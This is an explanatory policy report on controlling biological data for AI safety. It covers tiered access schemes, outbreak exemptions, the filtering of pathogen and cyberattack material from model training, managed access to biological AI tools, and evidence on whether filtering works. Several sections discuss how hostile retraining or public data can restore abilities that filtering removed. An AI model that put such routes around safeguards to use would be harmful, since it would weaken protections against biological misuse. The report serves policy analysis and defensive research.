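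RAND researchers have continued to support tiered access. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Guerra called for "biodata factories" to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with controlled access to the datasets most open to misuse. This answers part of the case for openness, because the government would pay for more useful data while restricting some of it.

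*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes considerably further. It cites RAND's three categories and the BDL research, but it addresses biological data in general. It proposes a central federal office to store biological datasets, set standards for them and manage access. Congress would require developers of the most advanced AI models to disclose what categories of biological data they had trained on. The Commerce Department would consider export controls on some training data, and the government would review foreign access to high-risk datasets.

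Bloomfield and colleagues would keep most data open, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues write that more restrictive and consistent controls "need to replace the open access norms prevalent today," though they also want faster access for accredited researchers. Their proposals extend beyond new data and viruses, and their central office would also cover synthetic data, which AI systems generate to resemble real measurements.

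They also disagree about NIH. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes a good model and want NIH to extend its tiered access to more of the datasets used in AI training. Bloomfield and colleagues cite NIH's access committees as a warning. The committees can take months to answer a request, scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The Bloomfield group would prefer an independent Pathogen Data Board, with rules that also bind privately funded scientists.

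Much of the difference between Pannu and the Belfer report comes from the threats they address. Pannu worries mainly about small groups and individuals, and thinks data controls would serve China's interests as well as America's. The Belfer report treats biological data as a strategic asset and access by adversary nations as a security risk. In June 2026, members of both houses of Congress introduced similar legislation that would designate biological data a strategic national resource. Under that approach, a government might restrict a large collection of human genomes because it is valuable to a competitor, even if it would be useless for making a weapon.

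Defenders of openness fear this kind of expansion. No narrow rule exists yet for officials to stretch, but a proposal for a small exception is already circulating alongside a much larger one that cites it. A law that combined the two aims would be harder to keep narrow. It could also make the international cooperation Pannu hopes for less likely, because China would have little reason to adopt controls that Washington presented as a way to stay ahead of China.

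### Would the scheme have slowed the response to COVID-19?

In the post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, Turner praises the BDL scheme but doubts that it would work smoothly in an emergency. Whether controls would have slowed the response depends on which data the scientists needed, and when.

The first genome would have been BDL-1 under the scheme's definitions. Pannu notes that a researcher in China shared it without asking the government for permission. If the genome had been available only through a BDL-1 repository, a vaccine company with an account could have downloaded it within minutes. An unregistered scientist at a small hospital might have waited longer, depending on how the repository checked new users.

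Vaccine designers also relied on earlier research into the related virus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. That research had shown that the spike protein on the virus's surface was a good target. If the BDL scheme had been in force at the time, some of the detailed measurements would probably have been BDL-3, but published papers would still have included the general conclusion about the spike protein, which was what the designers needed most.

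The scheme could have caused real delay with the new functional studies. These included the early work on how the virus attached to human cells and later studies of how changes in the spike protein affected infection and helped the virus escape antibodies. Turner thinks these data could have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4. Researchers would then have needed approval for each use, at a time when many were changing their plans every few days.

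Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the problem. In a passage of the *Science* paper that Turner quotes, they recommend that governments set up expert panels that could lift restrictions on "relevant data during a disease outbreak." *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* instead recommends that policymakers remove restrictions on data about pathogens "causing a significant and ongoing disease outbreak." Read strictly, this second version would have kept data on the 2003 SARS virus restricted in 2020, just when they became useful, because that virus was not causing an outbreak.

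It is also unclear how quickly anyone would act. Turner points out that a panel would have had to decide in January 2020, before its members knew how serious the new virus was and possibly before they had met. Waiting for an official declaration would have been safer for the panel but slower. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, 20 days after the genome appeared, and did not call the outbreak a pandemic until March 11, after vaccine design had begun.

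Clinical trials and manufacturing took months, and Pannu stresses that the computer design of the vaccine was very fast and was not the bottleneck. But design had to come first, so a delay of even a few days could have set back everything that followed by the same amount.

The simplest remedy would be to decide in advance what would lift the restrictions. They could lift automatically when health authorities confirm that a new virus is spreading between people, for example, and the panel could reimpose them if the alarm proved false. Governments could also give vaccine companies and public-health laboratories standing approval before any outbreak. The expedited access that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose for accredited researchers could serve this purpose, though their chapter on data has no outbreak exemption. Standing approval would not have helped the many scientists who first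 began working on coronaviruses in the spring of 2020.

One drawback of a fast exemption is that reimposing the restrictions would not bring back data that people had already downloaded. Laboratories study a virus most intensively during an outbreak, so the exemption could release some of the most informative data the scheme was meant to protect, and what a model learned from them might apply to related viruses. Turner observes that the case for restricting data is strongest when open access matters most. One compromise would be to drop project-by-project approval during an outbreak but keep the accounts and logs, so that any registered scientist could start work the same day without the data becoming permanently public.

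## The case for publishing openly and filtering at the developer

Under the third position, scientists publish as they do now, and AI developers leave the hazardous data out when they train their models. Because the data are never restricted, nobody has to decide when to lift restrictions. In January 2020, vaccine designers would have had every new measurement on the day scientists posted it. A developer assembling a training set a year later could still have left out the most worrying measurements.

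Wrongly filtering out a harmless dataset also does less harm than wrongly restricting it. Scientists can still open a file that a developer has filtered out, but they have to apply for one that a funder has restricted. The model will be less capable in that subject, but the developer can put the dataset back before training the next model. Failing to filter out a hazardous dataset is harder to fix if the model's weights are released, because nobody can recall them.

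### How a filter works

The developer first has to define what counts as hazardous. For a biological model, the definition can be a list of organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) sets out six categories, each inside the one before. From broadest to narrowest, they cover all viral proteins plus similar proteins from other organisms, all viruses, viruses that infect eukaryotes, viruses that infect humans, pathogens of particular concern, and a single type of influenza. Sorting sequences this way is fairly easy because public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from.

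Text is harder to sort, since a history of biological weapons and a set of instructions for making one may share much of their vocabulary. Developers therefore use a classifier, a program that scores each document for how likely it is to be hazardous. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compared six kinds. The simplest counted names from a list of dangerous agents, and the one that needed the most computing power used a large language model to judge each document against written rules. The researchers had no documents labeled by experts, so they had a language model write hazardous and harmless examples. The large model did best on these, but running it on the whole training collection would have taken too much computing power, so they used a much smaller model that did nearly as well.

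The developer then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold, trains a model on the rest, and compares it with a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues kept the two training sets the same size so that any difference in results would come from the content they removed, not from the amount of data. They tested both models on weapons-related questions and on harmless subjects, especially ordinary chemistry and biology, where performance drops first when a filter removes too much.

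Testing the finished model is essential, because a classifier can do well on invented examples and badly in practice. When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second check on the small one's choices, the trained model scored slightly higher on weapons questions. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented examples.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a developer has a million biology papers, 1,000 of them hazardous, and a classifier that scores each paper from 0 to 1. These invented figures show what three thresholds might do:

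| Threshold | Hazardous papers removed | Hazardous papers missed | Harmless papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 9,100 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 10 | 99,010 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 300 more hazardous papers and loses 8,700 more harmless ones, or 29 for each additional hazardous paper caught. Lowering it further to 0.1 catches only 90 more hazardous papers and loses another 89,910 harmless ones, or 999 for each. The 0.5 threshold is the best of the three if keeping out one hazardous paper is worth losing more than 29 harmless papers but fewer than 999.

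The losses grow so fast because harmless papers vastly outnumber hazardous ones. Most of the losses would also be in subjects close to the hazard. At the middle setting, the filter removes less than 1 percent of all harmless papers, but if the collection had 20,000 harmless papers on viruses and all the losses came from those, the model would miss nearly half of them. That would be a serious loss for a virologist who relies on the model, even though the papers would still be online.

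The number of papers a filter misses is also only a rough guide to the remaining danger. Scientific papers repeat one another, so if a filter misses ten papers out of 1,000, a model might learn much of what the other 990 contained from those ten, or it might learn nothing important.

### Who has filtered, and why

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, is the best-known biological example. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, citing "potential ethics and safety risks," according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues confirmed that the model predicted the excluded genomes poorly. They then released the weights, the code and the filtered training data. Pannu was a co-author, and a year later she and Bloomfield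 proposed restricting some data before release, so it is possible to support both approaches.

The company EvolutionaryScale similarly filtered the training data for ESM3-open, the smaller, downloadable version of its protein model ESM3. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a different biological model, reports that the company removed viral sequences and select agents, and cites this as an example of how developers have responded to fears that biological models could help create dangerous viruses.

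Developers of open-weight language models filter training data partly because they have few alternatives. EleutherAI explains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that training a model to refuse requests, or screening what users ask, can plausibly work only when people reach the model through an interface the developer monitors. In the research behind the post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data instead. Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that filtering could help developers "balance safety and innovation in open-source AI." OpenAI also filtered the training data of an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge," according to a document quoted by Fortune (2025). The AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, so filtering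 can support open models as well as open data.

Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it has other safeguards available. Chen and colleagues studied filtering anyway because company policy commits Anthropic to limiting the spread of weapons information, and because methods for removing knowledge after training often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities. Their filter modestly reduced a test model's score on weapons questions without a significant loss in its other abilities. However, a member of Anthropic's safeguards staff later wrote that the company had decided against this approach for chemical and biological weapons, because narrow filters had made little difference and a filter broad enough to work would probably have made the models much less useful for science.

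In the most recent case, in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot had traced the model's growing hacking ability to security-related content in its general training data and to a set of security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot cut both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

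Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This goal is limited because it allows an open model to be dangerous as long as a more capable one already exists. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting more organizations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

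### Open data with a restricted model

A developer can also train on everything and control who uses the resulting model. Carter and Butchello (2026) describe such a system in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a January report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization. They sort biological AI tools into four risk levels. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, and validated with new measurements of what different variants do, would be level 4.

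Anyone could download a level 1 tool. Level 2 would require an identifiable user with a legitimate affiliation, which the developer might check through an institutional email address. Level 3 would also require a reason for using the tool and a firmer identity check, such as a video call. Level 4 would require a specific project, with evidence such as a grant document. If the developer hosted the model itself and offered it only through an online interface, users would face the requirements of the next level down.

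Carter and Butchello treat online access more leniently because the developer can watch for unusual use and keep safeguards in place. Online access can also help more people use the tool, since they don't need a powerful computer or the skill to install the model. AlphaFold 3, the successor to the protein model described earlier, already works roughly this way. Anyone can use a version of it online, and noncommercial researchers can download the weights. The online version blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*.

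However, open data makes a restricted model easier to copy. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that a competent person with the code, the training data and enough computing power could build an equivalent model. They suggest that the cost of computing may be enough of a barrier for some models, but many biological models are small. Even withholding the code may not help for long. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, an ability that could undermine restrictions on access. Restricting a model therefore works best when its training data is private, and Carter and Butchello note that controlling the data can be a way to control the model.

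University laboratories also have little incentive to restrict their models. Turner, who sits on promotion committees, wrote in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* that these committees have only recently learned to value open-source software, and that most would not give similar credit for a managed release. A laboratory that managed access would have to pay to host the model and check its users for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting for developers who manage access properly, which would reduce the cost but would not solve the problem with promotion.

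Developers can combine filtering with restricted access. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of a model during training. A developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep it in the version for trusted users. Anthropic has studied a method of this kind but has not tested it on its largest models. It warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

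### Terms that forbid AI training

A funder could also leave data public under terms that forbid some kinds of AI training. The All of Us ban on training outside models is a partial precedent. So is GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes that requires users to register and accept its terms before they see any data. But both know who their users are, and terms are harder to enforce on a file that anyone can download without an account. US copyright law does not protect facts, so the terms on a table of measurements would rest largely on contract, and a person who gets the table from someone else may never have agreed to them.

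Such terms also conflict with the usual meaning of an open license and with SPARC's request that anyone be free to train models on federally funded data. They can be expensive to write, too. Carter and Butchello describe a small foundation that shares datasets for training biological models. It found that no single license met the needs of all its data contributors, and developing a suitable approach took significant time and legal fees.

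The terms might be more useful as a label than as a legal barrier. A scientist who has measured how variants of a virus behave can label the hazard more accurately than a classifier can. A machine-readable mark on the file would let a cooperative developer remove the file from its training data without guessing. But an attacker would ignore the mark and might even search for it.

### Can developers be relied on?

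Developers often decide what is hazardous without expert advice. Most of the organizations Carter and Butchello studied thought their tools or data posed some biosecurity risk, but many had reached that judgment case by case, with little guidance. Teams also make very different choices. The Evo 2 developers excluded all viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi. The makers of Protein Set Transformer could hardly exclude them all, because their model is designed for studying viruses. They judged the risk low, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in their training data infect humans. Both decisions are defensible, but each team was judging the risk of its own work.

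Developers could instead apply categories written by biosecurity experts. The BDL scheme could serve this purpose even if no repository restricted anything, since developers could leave out data labeled BDL-3 or BDL-4. But the scheme still lacks detailed rules, and publishing a detailed list could direct attackers to the most hazardous data.

A common list would not help with developers who refuse to filter. In Moonshot's own hacking test, its released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the cuts. But a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so an attacker could use that model instead.

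Supporters of filtering can reply that it still helps if the developers of the most capable models do it, because attackers are left with a weaker tool. This reply is reasonable for general-purpose language models, since few companies can afford to train the best ones, but it is less convincing for the smaller biological models that a single laboratory can build.

Public-access mandates cannot make anyone filter, either, because a company that downloads a dataset from a public repository has made no promise to the agency that funded the data. An agency could require filtering when its grant pays for the model itself, which would cover many university developers, but reaching private companies would probably take a new law. The Belfer Center's proposed disclosure rule for training data would be a first step. Governments have also begun to target dangerous abilities directly. In October 2026,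 according to AsiaOne, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software.

Any such law would need a way to check compliance. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training. Outsiders can sometimes work out what data a company used. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave language models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Only Anthropic's latest models could predict it, so Tu concluded that Anthropic had trained them on large numbers of protein sequences. Showing from outside that a developer had removed one particular dataset would be much harder, so inspectors would probably need to see the training records.

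Even a perfect filter leaves the original papers online, where a model with web access can read them. O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* research, has warned that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. A model that reads one paper still lacks the background it would have gained from training on thousands, so filtering should still provide some protection. But that protection will probably shrink as models get better at reasoning from what they have just read. Companies that host their own models can add safeguards such as monitoring, but developers who publish their weights cannot see how people use them.

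## Does leaving data out make models less able to do harm?

Filtering and withholding hazardous data work only if models trained without it are worse at the dangerous tasks it would have helped with. In published experiments, filtering has usually weakened the targeted ability without weakening most others, but the effect may not last once other people can retrain the model. All the experiments measured stand-ins for dangerous abilities, such as answering exam questions or predicting the properties of viral proteins.

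### Does the targeted ability fall?

Some early evidence came from two biological models whose developers left viruses out of the training data as a precaution. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the open version of ESM3 was still trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins after the removal. Maiwald and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that the removal made the model substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but did little damage to its predictions for other proteins.

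Evo 2's developers reported that it was poor at predicting the viruses they had excluded from its training data. When they prompted it for those viruses, it produced only random DNA, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. It might have been poor at predicting those viruses anyway. To measure a filter's effect, researchers need a second model that differs only in its training data.

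Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained such pairs of language models. They tested them on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. The unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of the questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8 percent, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Since each question has four options, a model that guessed every time would score about 25 percent. Chen and colleagues therefore compared how far each model was above that level:

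(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering lowered the score by only 2.9 points, but that was about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which is why the reported reduction is 33 percent. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how few questions the unfiltered model could answer without guessing. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 questions in 100 without guessing, and the filtered one about 8. The filter worked, but the result is weak evidence of how it would affect a model that could answer most of the questions.

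*Deep Ignorance*, a study led by O'Brien and Casper, found a larger effect. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on about 550 billion word fragments. They continued until the unfiltered model could answer about half the questions on the biology part of WMDP, so there was more knowledge for a filter to prevent. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second program to review the documents flagged in the final stage and restore the harmless ones, so only 4.96 percent of that stage's documents were removed.

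The filtered models did no better than chance when the test did not list the answer options, and somewhat better when it did. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, so the version without options is probably the better measure of knowledge. They also chose to remove too much data rather than too little, which may be another reason their result was stronger than Anthropic's.

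Maiwald and colleagues published the most thorough experiment on biological models through the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At most sizes, they compared an unfiltered model with four filtered ones, one for each of the four broadest of their six filtering categories. The narrowest of these four was viruses that infect humans. At 3 billion parameters, they tried only the two broadest filters.

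One of their tests used existing laboratory measurements of how mutations change a protein. For example, a laboratory might have measured how well 1,000 variants of a viral protein work. The model ranks the same variants without seeing the measurements, and the researchers compare its ranking with the laboratory's. If there are no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of variants and *d* is the difference between a variant's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

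For the largest model, Maiwald and colleagues found that removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of viral measurements. At 650 million parameters filtering lowered it by 0.068, and for smaller models there was no statistically significant drop. The reason is that the smaller models were not good at this task even with the viral data. The table shows how much the average correlation rose between the smallest and the largest model:

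| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| All viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models got only 36 percent of the improvement that greater size brought on viral proteins, with a wide uncertainty range of 13 to 60 percent. They got almost all of the improvement on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that also found filters had more effect on larger language models. This is encouraging for supporters of filtering, since people usually worry about larger models.

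However, most of the effect was in one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. This was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had become worse. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by only 0.018. The unfiltered models were best at modeling retroviruses, so filtering could worsen their predictions most there. An average over all viruses can therefore make a filter look more effective than it is for a particular virus. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each combination of model size and filter only once, because training is expensive, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

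### Do harmless abilities survive?

Most of the harmless abilities that researchers tested survived filtering. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, computer code, or ordinary chemistry and biology at the threshold they chose. Their mathematics results were noisy, and filtering appeared to help at some thresholds and hurt at others.

O'Brien and colleagues likewise found no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge, even though their strong filter discarded about one document in twelve. They replaced the discarded text, so the filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one. But their claim is about abilities unrelated to biology. A filter that removes any document with two listed terms will discard many ordinary biology papers, and a biologist would want to know how that affects the model.

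The evidence is strongest for protein models. Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal workings contained information about which distant parts of a folded protein touch. For the largest model, removing all viral proteins from the training data reduced precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and improved it on other proteins by 0.6 points. For the model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but still only 4.8 percent of the training data. The loss on viral proteins was about 1.6 times as large with the broadest filter, and performance on other proteins hardly changed.

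These tests, however, count only non-viral work as harmless. A vaccine designer may need predictions about a virus, which the filter is meant to prevent. A narrower filter would help some of these users, because Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families had little effect on the model's performance with others. If the developer removed only the viruses that infect people, the model could still be useful to someone who studies viruses of bacteria.

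This result only partly answers the National Academies' doubt that anyone could identify in advance which data to leave out so that a model lacks a dangerous ability but keeps a useful one. Maiwald and colleagues separated viruses from other organisms, and one viral family from another. The Academies were concerned with the harder problem of separating harmful from beneficial predictions about the same kind of virus, which no experiment described here has solved. For language models, the Anthropic employee who wrote that an effective filter would sacrifice too much scientific usefulness gave no figures to compare with the published ones.

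### Does the effect last?

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so a filter's effect has to survive retraining. Chen and colleagues did not test whether it does and listed the question as future work.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with language models. Models trained on filtered data withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary retraining on unrelated text also did not restore the missing knowledge. This is a substantial advantage because people routinely adapt open-weight models and could otherwise weaken a safeguard by accident.

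Casper went too far in the University of Oxford announcement by saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." O'Brien and colleagues, including Casper, acknowledge that they did not try very much retraining in absolute terms, and that someone able to retrain a model a little could probably do more. None of the defenses they tested, alone or combined, withstood every kind of attack.

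Maiwald and colleagues found that in protein models, the effect of filtering does not last if the removed data can still be obtained. Earlier work on Evo 2 had suggested the same, but there was no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned.

To test how well filtered models could use information they read after training, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well with these passages. But the questions were designed to be trivial for a nonexpert who had read the passage, so the test does not show whether a filtered model could make good use of several difficult papers.

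Filtering also seems to work better for precise knowledge than for general behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which removing toxic or other harmful text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model needs specific documents to learn a scientific fact, but can be rude or agree to a harmful request without having seen many examples. If they are right, the failures of filtering in those other areas are only weak evidence against filtering pathogen data.

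### Filtering depends on what stays public

The value of filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore depends partly on how much of the removed data remains public. This is a problem for people who want to publish everything and leave safety to developers. A developer might remove a dataset before training and release the model, only for someone else to download the same dataset from a public repository and retrain the model on it. Filtering might still stop people who lack the skill to do this, but it would be a poor reason to consider the model safe regardless of who uses it.

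The problem is common because biological models are often open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a detailed assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 percent of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

The finding on retraining supports Bloomfield and colleagues' argument that controls on new data would make open models safer to release. Maiwald and colleagues similarly write that it may be necessary to control access to the models or the data. They find their results encouraging for data controls because their models needed data from a viral family to become good at modeling it. If the data are already public, a developer with serious concerns would do better to keep the model's weights private.

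Hazardous information about a subject is often scattered across many papers, and someone has to find and select the useful ones before retraining a model. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining good data could become the main obstacle to restoring an ability that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the effort of finding and preparing data, because most of the data that matters for protein models is already public, but they note that this may not be true for other kinds of models and data.

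If collecting the data is the obstacle to misuse, a convenient collection is more worrying than the same information spread over hundreds of papers. The FAIR principles exist to make data easy to find and combine, which removes work that would otherwise slow down someone trying to misuse it. This is a reason to review large, standardized sets of pathogen measurements more carefully than individual articles, but not to make ordinary biological data less FAIR.

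These experiments offer less support for the Biosecurity Data Levels than they might seem to, because they removed sequences or text, while the scheme's strictest controls apply to functional data. The assumption that functional data is especially important has not yet been tested. The best experimental evidence is about viral sequences, where withholding data can now do the least because so many are already online.

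### Test scores and real harm

A lower test score does not necessarily mean less danger. WMDP tests harmless knowledge related to biological threats, and a person could know all the answers and still be unable to make a weapon. Maiwald and colleagues warn that their measurements are also indirect, and that no benchmark yet shows how much a fall in a protein model's scores reduces biological risk. A drop of 0.124 in rank correlation might make a model useless for some purpose, or might only mean that a scientist has to test more variants to find a good one.

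In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues use the Virology Capabilities Test to illustrate how far a written test can be from laboratory work. The test asks about problems that come up in laboratory experiments. The best model answered 43.8 percent of questions correctly, while virologists scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. These scores don't show that anyone with a chatbot could outperform a virologist in the laboratory, because answering questions about an experiment is only part of carrying one out.

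A randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 gives more direct evidence about what novices can do. In the trial, 153 people with little experience attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some of them with access to AI models. Chan and colleagues report that the models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the tasks, but did modestly help them get further along. Earlier studies by OpenAI and RAND, which looked at written answers and plans, also found no statistically significant benefit from AI.

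If AI gives novices little practical help, filtering its training data cannot prevent much harm by novices. But a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and a modest benefit could matter if many people tried to do harm. The trial compared people who had AI with people who did not, so it can suggest how much AI helped, but not how much of that help filtering would have removed.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since then. Chan and colleagues describe a later analysis that disputes the reassuring reading of such trials, on the grounds that people have overestimated the importance of hands-on experience and that newer models can give accurate guidance on demanding laboratory work. The trial is still good evidence about novices using mid-2025 models, but it offers little reassurance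 about the models of December 2026.

AI already appears to help novices much more with work they can do on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also suggest that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Filtering might therefore matter more for people with this training, even if it made little difference to beginners.

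None of these trials provides much evidence about biological models, whose users are usually scientists. Chan and colleagues note that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Such a pathogen would need several properties at once, including the ability to reproduce in people and spread between them, so predicting one property solves only a small part of the problem. It is therefore hard to say how much safety a filter adds, though the ability to predict one property could still be useful to someone with the skill to do the rest.

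### What would settle the question

The most useful measurement still missing is how much each type of data contributes to a given ability. Maiwald and colleagues have measured this for viral sequences, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* calls for systematic tests that would cover other types of data too.

Removing one type of data at a time may not be enough, because two types can substitute for each other. These invented scores show how:

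| Training data | Score on a dangerous task |
|---|---|
| Sequences and functional data | 60 |
| Sequences only | 57 |
| Functional data only | 56 |
| Neither | 30 |

Removing only the functional data lowers the score by 3 points and removing only the sequences lowers it by 4, but removing both lowers it by 30. If real models behaved like this, withholding functional data would achieve little as long as the sequences stayed public. If removing only the functional data lowered the score to 35 instead of 57, the case for the higher BDL levels would be much stronger.

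To decide whether to release a new dataset, a funder would need to compare a model trained on everything already public with one trained on the same data plus the new dataset. The new dataset might add almost nothing to what is online even if it looks alarming by itself, or it might fill an important gap even if it is only a dull table of measurements. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison from time to time, because the value of a dataset can change as more data become public and training methods improve.

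They would also need to find out how far abilities carry over between organisms. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* explains that restricting viral data will accomplish little if a model can learn enough about pathogens from distantly related organisms. The filtered protein models improved on viral proteins as they grew, even though they had trained on none, so some knowledge does carry over. But they improved much less than the unfiltered models. Nobody knows whether that gap would remain in much larger models or in other designs. The models in the experiment belong to a family that performs relatively poorly on viral proteins, and Maiwald and colleagues caution that filtering may have less effect on models that can look up related proteins while they work.

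Finally, researchers would have to test how the scores relate to what people can do. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues could give one group an unfiltered model and another a filtered version of it, and have both groups do harmless tasks that require similar skills. Chan and colleagues recommend measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, and reporting results by users' level of expertise. This would show, for example, whether a filter slows down students but makes no difference to experienced scientists.

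Such experiments carry their own risk, because researchers have to build the unfiltered model to measure what filtering does. Maiwald and colleagues used public data but still did not release their models, filtered datasets or retraining code. A test of restricted functional data would need stricter precautions, probably including a trusted research environment with enough computing power to train a model.

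## Do the open-data rules already allow hazardous data to be withheld?

The rules mostly allow hazardous data to be withheld. The 2022 White House memorandum, the NIH data policy and the OPEN Government Data Act all allow exceptions, which a funder could use to put hazardous data under controlled access. But none of the three mentions biosecurity or AI training, so a scientist would have to argue that a general word such as "security" or "ethical" covers the case. The rules leave less room for exceptions when it comes to papers, and other laws complicate any option between publication and secrecy.

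Suppose a university laboratory has an NIH grant to measure how well thousands of variants of a human virus evade antibodies. The scientists want to publish their conclusions but release the full table of measurements only to approved users.

### Exceptions for data

Under the 2022 memorandum, the data behind a paper become public by default, subject to limits that agencies describe in their plans. Nelson listed legal, privacy, ethical, technical, intellectual property and security limits, and added in a footnote that these include national security concerns. In another footnote, Nelson suggested ways to share data without making them public, such as secure research data centers, data use agreements and leaving out sensitive variables. Most of these methods come from work on privacy, but Nelson did not restrict them to data about people.

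Each agency also controls its own implementation of the memorandum, as OSTP explained in *Frequently asked questions 2022 public access policy guidance* (2022). The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue, so an outsider could not use it to force an agency to release the laboratory's table.

The NIH data policy's list is shorter, covering "legal, ethical, or technical" factors. In response to public comments, NIH clarified that these factors are not limited to data from human participants. It also wrote that limits on later use should be passed on with the data, and that data with such limits need access controls. University of Rochester Medical Center's *What data needs to be shared under the DMS Policy?* quotes NIH as expecting researchers to share data in ways "consistent with privacy, security, informed consent, and proprietary issues."

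NIH's examples are less helpful to the virus laboratory. Slides from AMIA, a medical informatics society, list the justifiable reasons for limiting sharing as participants' consent, their privacy or safety, laws or policies that prohibit disclosure, agreements with other parties, and data that are impractical to digitize. The list does not include danger to the public. The laboratory could reasonably call it an ethical factor, but UC Merced's *FAQ* warns researchers that they need a "compelling rationale," which NIH will assess. NIH's previous policy, from 2003, was clearer. According to the National Academies, it let researchers seek exemptions specifically for biosafety or national security.

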